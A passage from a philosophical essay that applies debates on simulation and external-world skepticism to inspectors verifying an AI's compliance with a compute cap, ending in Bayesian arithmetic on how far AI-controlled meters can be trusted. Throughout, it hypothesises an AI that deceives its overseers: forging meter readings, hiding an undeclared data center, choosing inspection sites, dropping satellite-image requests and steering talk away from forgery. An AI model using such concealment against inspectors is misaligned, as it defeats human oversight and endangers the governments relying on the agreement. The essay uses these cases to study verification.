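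The last step seems the weakest. A lie that GPT-4 told about a puzzle is slight evidence about an AI that might be billions of years more advanced. Chalmers replies that it is reasonable to hope such an AI would have made progress on bias and misinformation. He admits that observation supports Schneider, since our world is full of both. But people spread plenty of misinformation on their own, so we would expect to find it in an unsimulated world too.

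The compute-cap example doesn't depend on the first two steps, because the AI already exists and people know it runs their networks. They only have to ask whether it would deceive them and whether it could.

### Intending to deceive and succeeding

Chalmers replies to Schneider that an AI can intend to deceive people without succeeding. The machines in *The Matrix* may have wanted people to believe in tables that don't exist. If Chalmers is right about simulations, the tables do exist and are made of bits, and machines that think otherwise make a philosophical mistake.

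He treats Pandora's fake laws similarly. When physicists in the simulation work out how things fall, their theory is about their own world, whose laws Pandora wrote. They would be wrong if they thought the same laws held outside the simulation, but hardly anyone inside has a view about that. So their ignorance of the outer world doesn't make them mistaken about their own.

The fake history is harder to defend this way. Suppose Pandora started her world last year and planted ruins of an empire that never existed there. People's beliefs about the empire are about their own world's past, and they seem simply false.

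Chalmers can accept this, because he separates global misinformation, which would deceive people about their entire world, from local misinformation about particular facts. He says he has no clear picture of how simulators could misinform people globally, but he can clearly picture them doing it locally, with the same methods that people use to mislead each other. He calls this worrying, and he allows that skepticism is still a threat if, for every belief, there is some hypothesis on which it is misinformation.

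The point about failed intentions is a good one against Pandora, but it doesn't help an inspector much. The AI in the compute-cap example is trying to make her believe a false number, rather than believe in objects that don't exist, and Chalmers's reply gives no reason to expect the AI to fail.

### Worlds that are too small

Schwitzgebel asks how big our world would be if it were a simulation. It could range from every star and planet in the observable universe, in microscopic detail, to just you and what you can see right now, in a world that began five minutes ago and will end in another five. He calls a simulation "epistemically catastrophic" if it is so small that a substantial share of our everyday beliefs are false or refer to nothing.

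A simulation could be too small in several ways. It might contain only one city, or most of its apparent people might have no experiences. It might have started on April 1, 2024, with the fossils, old buildings and childhood memories already in place. It might also last only a few minutes and consist of a few dozen people listening to a philosophy talk. If some of them checked the sports news on their phones, the simulators could probably fake what they saw for that long.

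Schwitzgebel thinks that a substantial share of whatever probability we give to being in a simulation should go to small simulations. He mentions 10%, 50% and 90% as possible shares. Someone who has no idea why anyone would build a simulation can't be confident that it would be large. Nor can we assume without evidence that billions of people exist, because learning that we are in a simulation should make us reconsider such beliefs.

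The dispute therefore depends on evidence about what simulators would do. In his book, Chalmers argues that large simulations are simpler, because the simulators can write down a few laws and let them run, whereas a lone city needs fake news and false memories that all agree. Schwitzgebel answers that a planet contains far more people and objects than a city and would probably take more resources to simulate. The fake wouldn't have to be perfect either, because the simulators could repair any inconsistency the inhabitants noticed and rewrite their memories.

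Chalmers replies that producing false memories takes detailed simulation. Someone who returns to New York from San Francisco remembers particular streets and conversations, so the simulators would need a detailed model of San Francisco and of her trip. They might save effort by modeling her family in full, their friends roughly, and everyone else as stock images, but it is unclear how her fully modeled brother would interact with his roughly modeled friends. Chalmers therefore finds it hard to see a natural stopping point between a simulation of most of the earth and a tiny one, such as a simulation of someone who is just waking up and hasn't yet begun to remember anything. He thinks it would have been easier to simulate an isolated population before modern travel and telephones.

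Chalmers also counts heads, as Bostrom did. Suppose there are a million one-person simulations for every large one, and the large one holds a billion people. Then the share of simulated people who live in tiny simulations is:

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.001

Schwitzgebel accepts that the number of people matters but thinks the resources needed to simulate them could outweigh it. Our own simulations rarely model a billion individuals, and a climate model treats people only in aggregate. Chalmers answers that the million-to-one ratio already allows for this. The tiny simulations would have to outnumber the large ones by about a billion to one to hold as many people.

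The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows the ratio, and Chalmers doesn't rely on the calculation much. He allows at least a one-in-ten chance that, if we are in a simulation, it is small. That is a hundred times the share in the calculation. He says he has certainly not refuted the local forms of skepticism associated with small simulations.

### Partial, coarse and recent simulations

In his 2018 paper, Chalmers had already considered what people in limited simulations would be right about. If the simulation models only the solar system in detail and sketches the rest, he thinks the computers on their desks still exist, although many of their beliefs about distant galaxies are false. He compares this to an unsimulated universe that contains only the solar system and some convincing lights.

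A simulation might also be coarse, so that it models tables in detail but works out what atoms do only when that affects something larger. In this world, a table would have a mass and a position, but there might be no electrons and no properties that belong only to microscopic physics, such as spin. Both kinds of simulation would be hard to maintain, because someone might travel to the edge of the modeled region or repeatedly experiment on very small things.

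Someone who recently entered a simulation, like someone recently put in a vat, would be wrong mainly about the present. If she had instead just been created with all her memories, Chalmers is inclined to think that many of her beliefs would still be true, because creating those memories would require a model with the right structure. This last claim is more doubtful than the others, because even if a model built last week contained something with the structure of her tenth birthday party, she believes that the party happened years ago.

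All these cases undermine global skepticism, because the person is right about a great deal. But her mistakes are about distant, very small or recent things, such as the number of chips in a distant building today.

### Tampering with reasoning

Schwitzgebel's simulators can rewrite memories, which makes their job much easier. Chalmers agrees that simulators who could adjust people's perceptions, memories and reasoning might get by with cruder models, because nobody would notice the flaws. He treats this as a separate problem, because the trouble comes from the mind control rather than the simulation. He also admits that doubts about one's own reasoning are particularly hard to answer.

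A mild version of the problem already exists. In *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers describes experiments on "choice blindness", in which people pick the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then act as if the person had picked the other face and ask why. Much of the time, people don't notice the switch and explain a choice they never made. Chalmers imagines a drug that greatly strengthens the effect.

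If an AI could do this to an inspector, she might count 150,000 chips, write down 95,000, and sincerely explain the figure. An outside channel wouldn't help her, because she would misread whatever came through it. An AI that controls only instruments and messages can't do this to her. It might still spoil her conclusions if she calculates with software it can alter, but she can check a sum on paper.

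Godfrey-Smith (2024), the symposium's third commentator, raises a related worry about memory in *Simulation Scenarios*. Chalmers holds that someone who accepts his view can suspect that she is in a simulation without doubting her memories or background knowledge. Godfrey-Smith grants that she can, but asks what reason she has to trust memories that she thinks are "under the control of hidden agents with unknown motives".

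Chalmers's argument seems to be only a partial answer. It gives her reason to think her memories are mostly true if the simulators leave them alone. Whether they do depends on what they want, which she can't work out from the structure of her world. People in the compute-cap example have the same problem with their archives. They can guess the AI's motive, and if it has broken the agreement, that motive is a reason to distrust the records.

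### What it costs to hide one site

Chalmers's reply about San Francisco might seem to protect the inspectors too, because an AI that lied about chips might have to fake most of the world.

But unlike those simulators, the AI has a real world to work with and can leave nearly all of it alone. Suppose it declares 90,000 chips, which inspectors may visit and count as often and as carefully as they like, and keeps another 60,000 in a building that nobody knows about. The AI needs to fake only the information that would otherwise lead the inspectors to that building.

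Hiding something is also easier than inventing it. An imitation of a friend in California has to handle any question a New Yorker might ask. Nobody asks about a data center they have never heard of, and a satellite image of the site only has to show an ordinary warehouse. Sixty thousand chips is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out.

In his appendices, Chalmers relates the detail a simulation needs to how closely people observe it. If nobody watches a bowl of ice melt, a simulator only has to calculate the water's temperature the next day. If someone watches, the simulator needs a model of the melting, and if someone records it for scientific analysis, the model must be far more detailed. Simplifying a hurricane is riskier, because a hurricane leaves traces on everything around it, which somebody could analyze to discover the shortcut. Chalmers adds that simulators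 have much more leeway if they control which observations people make and when.

The hidden building is somewhat like the hurricane. Its heat and deliveries leave traces that the AI can't prevent, and a farmer down the road may hear the fans at night. The AI can alter the farmer's email to the authorities, but not what he tells his neighbor face to face. If anyone comes across the building in person, the AI has to hire them, mislead them, or risk their talking to an inspector.

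The AI also has some of the leeway that Chalmers gives his simulators. If it schedules the inspections, it can send people only to the declared buildings, and if it handles requests for satellite images, it can drop the ones that would show an undeclared building. Hiding one building may therefore take very little effort when people rely on the AI's channels. The difficulty of keeping a fake coherent gives some protection, mainly when people look at places the AI did not choose and compare what they found without using its networks.

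### Living inside the AI's simulation

In a more extreme case, the AI runs the whole world that people live in. Suppose their ancestors signed the agreement outside, then moved into a simulation on the AI's computers, and after many generations nobody remembers the outer world. The simulation contains data centers with 95,000 chips. Inspectors walk in, count the chips and get the number right.

On Chalmers's view, these inspectors have true beliefs about real chips made of bits. Outside the simulation, the AI might be using 90,000 chips or a million. The inspectors would have counted 95,000 either way, so they can't work out from their true beliefs whether the AI is keeping the agreement their ancestors made.

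There may be one exception, because running a simulation takes computing power. If the inspectors learned that they were in a simulation and could show that it needed more than 100,000 outer chips, they would know that the AI had exceeded the limit. But they would have to base the calculation on computers and physics inside the simulation. Chalmers discusses Fabien Besnard and Jonathan Birch's objection to Bostrom's argument, that evidence about computing power may be misleading if we are in a simulation. The same objection applies here, and it is stronger if the AI chose the laws that the inspectors are using. Even a reliable calculation could show only that the AI had broken the agreement, not that it had kept it, because if the simulation needed just 50,000 chips, the AI might be using any number of others for something else.

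Just after the move, the inspectors' ancestors still used "chip" to mean the outer chips, so they were wrong if they thought the 95,000 were all the chips the AI was using. Their descendants use the word to mean the inner chips and are merely ignorant of the outer ones. The AI could have been using a million chips throughout.

### Ignorance without error

The difference between ignorance and error matters a great deal in the debate about skepticism, because Chalmers wants to show that people in a simulation are not wrong about nearly everything. It matters much less to someone checking an agreement. Suppose one inspector trusts the displays and believes the AI is using 95,000 chips when it is using 150,000. Her colleague distrusts the displays and has no opinion about the number. The colleague has avoided a false belief, but she has no more evidence than the other inspector that the AI is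 within the limit.

Avnur's review of *Reality+* (2022) makes a similar complaint about Chalmers's whole reply to skepticism. A skeptic who says she doesn't know whether there are any tables could invent the word "tabby" for anything that plays the causal role of a table, and then say she knows there is a tabby in front of her. She would know as much as Chalmers does, and neither of them could tell whether a simulation, a dream or an ordinary physical process was causing the experience. According to the review, the important question is which possibilities a person can rule out, however she describes them.

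This seems too harsh on Chalmers. It is worth knowing that something in front of me will hold a lamp and bruise my shin, and the traditional skeptic didn't grant even that. But the review's standard is right for verification. To verify that the AI is within its limit, an inspector needs evidence against its using 150,000 chips. She lacks that evidence whether she has a false belief about the chips or no belief at all.

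In practice, an inspector who knows that she is ignorant is still better off than one who trusts misleading displays. She may ask for a site visit, while her colleague will sign the form and may never discover the mistake. Godfrey-Smith points out that a serious chance of being in a simulation would matter most for decisions with little feedback, such as whether to give money to protect a place one will never visit. Approving a report on a distant data center is another decision with little feedback.

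Chalmers could fairly reply that he never offered his argument as a way to check up on anyone. His view still helps the inspector because, if it is right, she can trust an ordinary count without first settling whether physics is computation or whether her whole world has a creator. So if she gets inside and counts 150,000 chips, the AI in her world has broken its agreement, whatever the chips are ultimately made of.

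## Other replies to skepticism and whether they help with checking an AI

Putnam and Chalmers deny that a person who had always lived in a skeptical scenario would be wrong about nearly everything. Many other philosophers accept that she would be, but argue that people with ordinary lives can still know they are not in her position, or can reasonably ignore the possibility.

Saying that "the inspector knows that the AI is within its limit" can conflate trust, knowledge and verification. She trusts the AI if she relies on it to keep the agreement, which can be reasonable without any check. To know that it is within the limit, she has to be right, and not just by luck. To verify it, she needs evidence that would probably have been different if the AI had exceeded the limit. A father who leaves his daughter with her grandmother trusts the grandmother and probably knows that the girl is safe,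 but he hasn't verified it.

### Moore's hands

Moore (1939), in *Proof of an External World*, held up his hands, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that external things exist. He called this a perfectly rigorous proof. He thought the premises of a proof must differ from the conclusion, the speaker must know them to be true, and the conclusion must follow from them. He compared his proof to proving that a page contains three misprints by pointing to each of them.

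Moore admits that he can't prove he has a hand in front of him, because he would first have to prove that he isn't dreaming. But he insists that "I can know things, which I cannot prove". Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, says more generally that we know that we know a lot, and that we know this better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. On this common-sense view, if the closure argument concludes that nobody knows they have hands, one of its premises must be false, even if we can't tell which.

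The usual objection to Moore's proof is that it could not settle a real doubt. Crispin Wright argues that an experience of a hand gives someone reason to believe in the hand only if they already have reason to believe in an external world, so the proof can't supply that reason.

An inspector who copied Moore might argue that the AI is using 90,000 chips, since the display shows 90,000, and that the display is therefore not hiding a breach. If she doubted the display beforehand, the argument gives her no better reason to trust it. Moore's main advantage was his certainty that he had hands, and nobody is that sure of the number of chips in a distant building.

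Moore wouldn't have recommended this argument. He says that anyone in his audience who suspected one of his hands was artificial could come up, look closely and press it. A suspicion that a display is false calls for the same kind of direct check. Moore's reply is useful to the inspector once she is inside the building, where she can count the racks without first refuting skepticism about the external world.

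### Whether concealment is a complicated hypothesis

Bertrand Russell granted that life might be a dream but thought that ordinary objects explain our experiences more simply. In *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*, Carter quotes Russell's example of a cat that appears in one part of a room and later in another. If the cat is real, it walked across the room and grew hungry while nobody was looking. If it is only a series of sensations, it did not exist in between, which leaves its growing hunger unexplained.

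*Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* raises the obvious objection that the ordinary world contains billions of people and far more objects, so it is odd to call it simpler than a world that contains only me. A good simulation could also keep track of the cat's position and appetite.

Vogel (1990) offers a more careful version in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*. As Carter explains it, Vogel concedes that a computer simulation could have a counterpart for every object and cause in the ordinary world, but he thinks the simulation hypothesis is less simple because it needs one extra rule. Two physical objects can't be in the same place at the same time, and Vogel takes this to be a necessary truth, which needs no further explanation. A computer could store the same coordinates for two objects, so the simulation hypothesis needs a rule to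 explain why it never does.

Carter replies that the supposed necessary truth is a discovery of physics. Electrons cannot share a state, but other particles, called bosons, can. Vogel has therefore relied on knowledge of the external world, which is what he was trying to justify. Carter sees this as an instance of a dilemma that Ernest Sosa posed. If we describe our experiences without assuming anything about the world, we may not have enough of a pattern to explain, but a richer description probably does assume something about the world. *Skepticism and elegance* (2013) adds that an object's having a property does not by itself explain why it appears to have it. Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, defends Vogel's general approach, arguing that a world of objects in space explains the spatial content of what we see better than the skeptical hypotheses do. Chalmers's more limited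 use of inference to the best explanation avoids much of this dispute.

Even if Russell and Vogel are right about the demon, their argument does little to rule out an AI that hides a breach. The demon hypothesis introduces a powerful being that nobody otherwise has reason to believe in, but everyone in the compute-cap example already accepts that the AI exists, runs the networks and can alter the readings. The hypothesis of a hidden breach adds some chips and a decision to conceal them, and that decision needs little explanation, since those who break agreements usually try to hide it. Honesty may still be the simplest explanation of clean records, as it is when a company's books balance, but that doesn't replace an audit.

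Agreement between different channels is also much weaker evidence when the AI runs all of them. Suppose the power meter, the satellite images and the shipping records all fit a figure of 90,000 chips. If three unconnected organizations ran these channels, they would have to conspire to support a false figure, so a true figure would be a much better explanation of the agreement. If the AI runs all three, its control explains the agreement about as well as 90,000 real chips would.

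Carter also discusses Bas van Fraassen's objection that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be only the best of a bad lot. An inspector might compare "the AI is honest" with "the AI has forged the meters" and reasonably prefer the first. But she would be wrong if every meter was accurate and the AI kept extra chips in a building she didn't know about.

Inference to the best explanation is more useful for catching a breach. Hidden chips use power when nobody is looking, just as Russell's cat gets hungry when nobody sees it. If a power station burns far more fuel than its customers' bills can account for, an undeclared data center may be the best explanation. But the inspector needs to get the fuel figures through an outside channel.

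### Possibilities that we may ignore

According to Dretske, a zoo visitor can know that an animal is a zebra without checking that it isn't a painted mule, as long as she can rule out the relevant alternatives, such as that it is an antelope. In *Epistemic Operators*, he counts an alternative as relevant if it might have come about in the existing circumstances had the actual situation not. The painted mule isn't relevant in an ordinary zoo, because a pen that didn't hold a zebra would hold some other undisguised animal.

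If the AI were not keeping to its limit, it would probably hide the breach, provided it had a motive to do so and controlled the channels. A concealed breach is therefore a relevant alternative by Dretske's test, even if a breach of any kind is unlikely.

Stine (1976), in *Skepticism, Relevant Alternatives, and Deductive Closure*, proposes a different test, on which an alternative is relevant only if there is some reason to think it is true. She uses an example that Alvin Goldman credits to Carl Ginet. Henry drives through the countryside, sees a barn and correctly believes it is one. Unknown to him, the region is full of papier-mâché copies of barns. He doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, because a copy is a relevant alternative. Stine thinks the copies probably wouldn't be relevant to Henry if they existed only in Sweden, or if they had once existed there and no longer did, but she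 admits that the case is not so clear.

Stine's test is more favorable to the AI. A bank clerk has a motive and the means to steal from the till, but that hardly gives us reason to think he has done so. The same could be true of an AI with a clean record. If some other AI had once forged its readings in another country, the inspector's position would resemble the Swedish case. If this AI had forged readings last year, another forgery would plainly be relevant. On Stine's view, then, people might know that an AI was keeping its agreement without having ruled out forgery, much as they might know that the clerk is honest even though banks still count the cash.

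Dretske and Stine also disagree about closure. Dretske says that the visitor knows the animal is a zebra but doesn't know that it isn't a painted mule. *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism* points out that rejecting closure is a serious drawback, because the principle seems so well motivated. An inspector who followed Dretske in a quiet case might have to report that she knew the AI was within its limit but didn't know whether it had forged the readings to hide a breach. Stine keeps closure and holds that the visitor does know that the animal isn't a painted mule, even though the visitor has no evidence for this and saying so would be odd. Such knowledge can't count as verification, because verification by definition requires evidence.

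### Lewis on what "know" means in different conversations

Lewis is a contextualist, which means he thinks the standard for "knowing" something changes with the conversation. On his definition, a person knows a claim if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those we are properly ignoring. Her evidence eliminates a possibility if her experiences and memories would have been different in it.

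Under Lewis's rules for what we may ignore, we may usually assume that perception, memory and other people's testimony are working properly. But we may never ignore what is true, so an inspector whose displays are false doesn't gain knowledge by believing them, however sensible it was to trust them. We also may not ignore a possibility that the person whose knowledge we are judging ought to take seriously, and when a mistake would be disastrous, that can include a possibility with only a slight probability.

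In his example of a murder trial, the jurors may ignore the possibility that a marvelously trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless the world's greatest dog-trainer was the victim's mortal enemy. The trainer's skill and hatred would make that possibility worth investigating, although they wouldn't prove it happened. An AI that runs the networks and would gain from extra chips is in much the same position as the trainer, and a mistake about it could do great harm.

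Another of Lewis's rules says that if we may not ignore one possibility, we may not ignore others that noticeably resemble it. In his example, I have every reason to think Donald is in San Francisco, and he is, but he has arranged for an accomplice to post me letters from Italy, which I haven't seen yet. Lewis says I don't know where Donald is, because my situation is too similar to one in which he has gone to Italy and is writing to me from there. An AI might likewise be using 90,000 chips and reporting this honestly, but have false readings ready in case it needs more chips. Lewis's rule suggests that an inspector who trusted the honest readings would be right about the number of chips but wouldn't know it.

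The most disputed rule is that nobody can properly ignore a possibility while attending to it. This explains why skepticism seems convincing in a philosophy seminar but silly afterward. It also means that a person can lose knowledge by thinking of new ways to be wrong. Critics object that mentioning a far-fetched possibility doesn't make it relevant, and Lewis calls this disagreement a standoff.

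If Lewis is right, an inspector can seldom claim to know that an AI is complying unless her evidence eliminates forgery, because her job is to think about forgery. Officials who never raised the subject might find it easier to claim such knowledge. An AI could help them keep that claim to knowledge by steering the conversation away from forgery, but this would not improve their evidence. Lewis himself says that how strongly jurors should believe the accused is guilty, and how they should vote, matter more than whether they count as knowing it.

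He also allows that some knowledge is better than other knowledge. If I look around my study without seeing Possum the cat, I may know that he isn't there. If I also open the desk drawers, I know it better, because I have eliminated possibilities I had been ignoring. By this standard, an inspector improves her knowledge each time she opens another building.

### Sensitivity and safety

Other philosophers define knowledge by what a person would believe if things were different. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives a condition that Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, now called sensitivity. Sosa later proposed safety in its place. For a person S and a claim p, the two conditions are:

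- Sensitivity: if p were false, S would not believe p.
- Safety: S would not believe p unless p were true.

Sensitivity and safety are different conditions, although in elementary logic "if not p, then S does not believe p" is equivalent to "if S believes p, then p". *Beware of Safety* explains that this equivalence fails for statements about what would happen. Sensitivity depends on whether S would still believe p in the closest situation where p is false, even if that situation is very unlike the actual one. Safety depends only on situations close to the actual one. Duncan Pritchard's version of safety requires the belief to be true in most nearby situations where S forms it by the same method, and in all of the very closest ones.

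My belief that I am not a brain in a vat is not sensitive, because if I were one I would still believe that I wasn't. It is safe if my life is ordinary and nothing like a vat is a near possibility. My belief that I have hands is both safe and sensitive, since if I had lost them in an accident I would have noticed. Nozick required sensitivity, so he concluded that I know I have hands but don't know that I am not a brain in a vat, which means giving up closure. I can know both under Sosa's condition, which requires safety instead.

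Sensitivity also seems too strict in everyday cases. In one of Sosa's examples, a man drops a bag of garbage down the chute in his building and believes it will soon be in the basement. He seems to know this, but he would still have believed it if the bag had snagged on the way down.

Now suppose that the AI is using 90,000 chips, has no use for more, and would not break the agreement in any situation close to the actual one, but would hide a breach if it committed one. An inspector reads 90,000 on the display and believes that the AI is complying. Her belief is safe because the AI complies in all nearby situations, but it is not sensitive, because the display would still show 90,000 if the AI were using 150,000 chips.

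If safety turns a true belief into knowledge, the inspector knows that the AI is complying. Zalabardo (2016) argues that some beliefs pass the safety test but fail the sensitivity test, and shouldn't count as knowledge. The inspector's belief could be one of them. A defender of safety might answer that we rely on people's good character all the time, and that it would be strange if we always had to check up on a friend to know that she had kept a promise.

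Even if this defense works, it may be that no one, including the inspector, can show that her belief is safe. That would require evidence about what the AI is disposed to do, and its logs and past record reach her through channels it can alter. A different AI that is using 90,000 chips today, but waiting for a convenient moment to add more, could show her exactly the same things, and her belief would then be true but unsafe.

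Sosa distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which comes from a reliable ability whether or not the person has any view about it, from "reflective" knowledge, which also requires the person to recognize that the ability is reliable. The inspector has at most animal knowledge. Her only evidence that the display has been right every day for a year comes from the display itself, so it would be circular to argue from that record that the display is reliable.

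The sensitivity of her belief can also depend on the AI's character. Suppose this AI would never cheat deliberately, and the most likely breach is an accident that it would report at once. Then the display would have looked different if the AI had broken the agreement, so she has verified compliance by reading it. But she can't tell that she has, because an AI that hid its breaches could show her the same display. If she wants to convince anyone else, she needs a check that would reveal a breach even if the AI tried to hide it.

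### Entitlement to trust without evidence

Every investigation takes something for granted. A chemist who weighs a powder assumes that her eyes work and that she isn't dreaming. Wright argues that people are entitled to trust such assumptions without evidence. Roughly, an investigator has this entitlement if she has no good reason to think the assumption is false and any attempt to check it would rely on further assumptions that are no more secure. Wright doesn't claim that this entitlement makes the assumption more likely to be true.

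Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, criticizes related replies on which we may reject skeptical hypotheses simply because they are skeptical. He objects that people who reply this way assert that our preference for the ordinary world is reasonable without explaining why. This approach also doesn't explain why skeptical hypotheses ever tempt us, when we reject a contradiction as soon as we recognize it. Wright's conditions provide part of the missing explanation, but a skeptic can still object that having no better option isn't a reason to think we are right.

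Vogel also shows that a rule of this kind can easily permit too much. In one example, Duke has taken a pill from one of two bottles but can't remember which. One held aspirin and the other LSD, which would certainly have made him hallucinate. He now seems to see a rabbit. If that were enough to justify believing that a rabbit is there, he could conclude that he had taken the aspirin, although his evidence doesn't favor either bottle. A defender of the rule could say that Duke's memory of the bottles cancels his reason for trusting his eyes. Vogel thinks the rule will then be of little use except against global hypotheses.

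The possibility that an AI has forged a meter reading is local, and an inspector who knows that the AI can do this is in a position like Duke's. Under Wright's conditions, she is not entitled to trust the display, because the AI's motive may give her a reason to doubt it and, in any case, she can check it by counting the chips. Counting relies on assumptions about her eyes that are more secure than any she makes about the AI. She is entitled to trust her eyes while she counts.

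This would change if an AI controlled perception itself, because no check would then rest on anything more secure than what the AI supplied. People who knew about its control would have good reason to doubt what they perceived and no entitlement to trust it. But if they suspected nothing, Wright's conditions would seem to entitle them to trust everything the AI showed them.

### Being justified and having verified

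Many philosophers accept that the beliefs of Descartes's victim are justified, which is similar to saying that people could be entitled to trust a complete deception. In the early 1980s, Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used the victim to object to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. She has the same experiences as an ordinary person and reasons from them just as carefully, so her beliefs seem just as justified, even though perception is unreliable in her world. Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem. Some reliabilists reply that she is only blameless, like someone who breaks a rule she had no way of knowing about. Others say that the process only has to be reliable in normal circumstances.

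The same comparison applies to two inspectors in different countries. Each examines the seal on a power meter, finds it intact, and reads a figure that fits 90,000 chips. Both do their job properly and have no reason for suspicion. The first meter is an outside channel. The AI tampered with the second before anyone sealed it and is using 150,000 chips, which puts the second inspector's government in danger. If Lehrer and Cohen are right, the inspectors are equally justified in believing that the AI is complying. But only the first has verified it, because only her meter would have shown a higher figure if the AI had broken the agreement.

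Conversely, if a colleague wrongly convinced the first inspector that her meter was rigged, she would no longer be justified in relying on it. But a breach would still have changed her reading, which could be useful evidence to someone who knew the meter was sound.

The second inspector is justified only because she has no reason to suspect the meter. Once she learns that the AI had a motive to alter the meter and could have reached it, she needs a new reason to trust the meter. Moore's and Wright's replies can support trusting her own eyes, and inference to the best explanation may support trusting channels that independent people run. None of these replies justifies trusting a meter that the AI can alter. If the AI is trustworthy, she may still count as knowing that it complies, by Stine's standard or Sosa's. Nozick's condition is the closest to what verification requires, because it depends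 on what she would believe if the AI had broken the agreement. To meet that condition whatever the AI intends, she has to count the chips herself or find a meter the AI can't alter.

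## What evidence shows when the AI under examination supplies it

Inspectors will often be unsure whether the AI can alter a particular meter. They may know that it runs the utility's network but not whether it has found a way into the meters. An inspector in this position can neither trust a reading completely nor ignore it. The underdetermination argument covers the extreme case, in which she would see the same reading whether or not the AI had broken the agreement. In less extreme cases like this one, she has to calculate how much the reading should change her mind.

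### One meter

Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the AI is using more than 100,000 chips. A meter at the site reads either "compliant" or "violation". If the AI is within its limit, the meter reads "compliant" 95% of the time and gives a false alarm the other 5%. If the AI is over its limit and can't alter the meter, the meter still reads "compliant" 10% of the time, perhaps because the extra chips were idle that day. These figures are made up to make different kinds of meter easy to compare.

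The likelihood ratio for a reading is:

L = P(reading | violation) / P(reading | compliance)

Multiplying the old odds by L gives the new odds, so a ratio below 1 counts in the AI's favor. For a "compliant" reading from a meter that the AI can't alter, L = 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105. The odds of a violation fall from 0.111 to about 0.0117, so the chance of a violation falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

Now suppose that an AI in breach controls the meter completely and makes its readings match those of a compliant site, including the usual number of false alarms. The meter then shows "compliant" 95% of the time, so L = 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and the chance of a violation stays at 10%. Leitz gave the same ratio for a brain in a vat, although here it applies to only one question.

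If there is a 50% chance that an AI in breach would control the meter, the probability of a "compliant" reading from a violator is an average of the two cases:

P(compliant reading | violation) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525

This makes L about 0.553, so the chance of a violation falls only to about 5.8%, five times what it would be with an honest meter.

A "violation" reading keeps more of its value. If the AI can't control the meter, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and the reading raises the chance of a violation from 10% to about 67%. If a violating AI has a 50% chance of controlling the meter, the ratio is 0.475 / 0.05 = 9.5, and the chance still rises to about 51%. An AI hiding a violation would rarely let the meter report one, so a "violation" reading suggests that the AI isn't controlling the meter. Such a reading can therefore be good evidence of a violation even when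 the AI might control the meter, although a meter like that is poor at ruling violations out.

### Ten meters that agree

The obvious response to one doubtful meter is to install more. Suppose there are ten, each with a 50% chance of being controlled by a violator, and all ten read "compliant".

If control of each meter is independent of control of the others, their ratios multiply. Ten ratios of 0.553 multiply to about 0.0027, which lowers the chance of a violation to about 0.03%. To deceive the inspector, an AI in violation would have had to gain control of nearly all the meters separately or be very lucky with the rest.

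But the AI may control either all of the meters or none of them, for instance because they all send their readings through one network. Then the ratio is:

L = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.105)^10 ≈ 0.5

The chance of a violation is now about 5.3%, more than 170 times the figure for independent control. If the AI controlled none of the meters, a violation would almost certainly have set off at least one alarm. Ten quiet meters therefore practically rule out a violation with no meters under the AI's control, but they are no evidence against one in which the AI forged all ten readings. The second meter lowers the chance from 5.8% to 5.3%, and the remaining eight together lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

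Adding an eleventh meter that the AI can't alter makes a large difference. If it also reads "compliant", its ratio of 0.105 multiplied by the 0.5 from the other ten gives about 0.053, and the chance of a violation falls to about 0.6%. The outside meter alone would have lowered that chance to 1.2%, so the other ten only halve it.

| Evidence, with every meter reading "compliant" | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a violation |
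|---|---|---|
| No meters | 1 | 10% |
| One meter the AI can't alter | 0.105 | 1.2% |
| One meter a violator fully controls | 1 | 10% |
| One meter a violator controls with probability 0.5 | 0.553 | 5.8% |
| Ten such meters, with independent control | 0.0027 | 0.03% |
| Ten such meters, with control of all or none | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| Those ten commonly controlled meters and one outside channel | 0.053 | 0.6% |

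The inspector sees the same ten readings whether the meters are under independent or common control, so she cannot determine from them which figure to use. She has to learn that from the wiring, the software, and the people who maintain the meters.

### The limit under common control

The result for ten meters is an instance of a general limit. Let c be the probability that an AI in breach controls every channel the inspector uses, and let E be everything she receives through them. Then:

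P(E | violation) = c × P(E | violation and control) + (1 − c) × P(E | violation and no control)

If the AI's imitation is perfect, P(E | violation and control) equals P(E | compliance). The last term can't be negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side smaller. Dividing what is left by P(E | compliance) gives:

L ≥ c

Adding more channels that agree cannot push the likelihood ratio below c. For n identical meters, each with ratio r when honest, the likelihood ratio is exactly L = c + (1 − c) × r^n. As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and L approaches c.

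An inspector can use this limit before she buys equipment. To lower her estimated chance of a violation from 10% to 1%, she needs a ratio of 1/11, or about 0.09. If she thinks a violator would have a 20% chance of controlling everything, no number of additional meters can bring that estimate below about 2.2%. Her money would be better spent on separating the meters from the AI's network or on sending someone to count the chips.

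The derivation assumes that a compliant AI leaves the readings alone. It also treats c as the probability of control given a violation, which may be higher than the probability that an arbitrary AI has control, because an AI that planned to exceed its limit would have a reason to take control of the meters beforehand.

Perfect imitation is the most demanding assumption, since keeping a fake coherent takes work. Suppose each forged reading has a 5% chance of containing a flaw the inspector would notice, and the flaws are independent. The AI then has about a 60% chance of forging ten readings without a noticeable flaw. If the inspector finds no flaw, the ratio falls from 0.5 to about 0.3, and the chance of a violation to about 3.2%. With fifty meters, the chance of a violation would fall to about 0.4%. Additional channels can therefore help even when the AI controls them, because they give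 it more opportunities to make a mistake. They would help much less if the AI's mistakes tended to occur together, or if it learned from the ones inspectors caught.

A record with no false alarms can also suggest forgery. Ten honest meters at a compliant site would all read "compliant" only about 60% of the time, because of false alarms. If an AI in breach always showed ten clean readings when it had control, those readings would be more likely under forgery than at a compliant site. The inspector's estimate of the chance of a violation would then fall only from 10% to about 8.5%. A hundred readings without a false alarm should raise her estimate above the original 10%.

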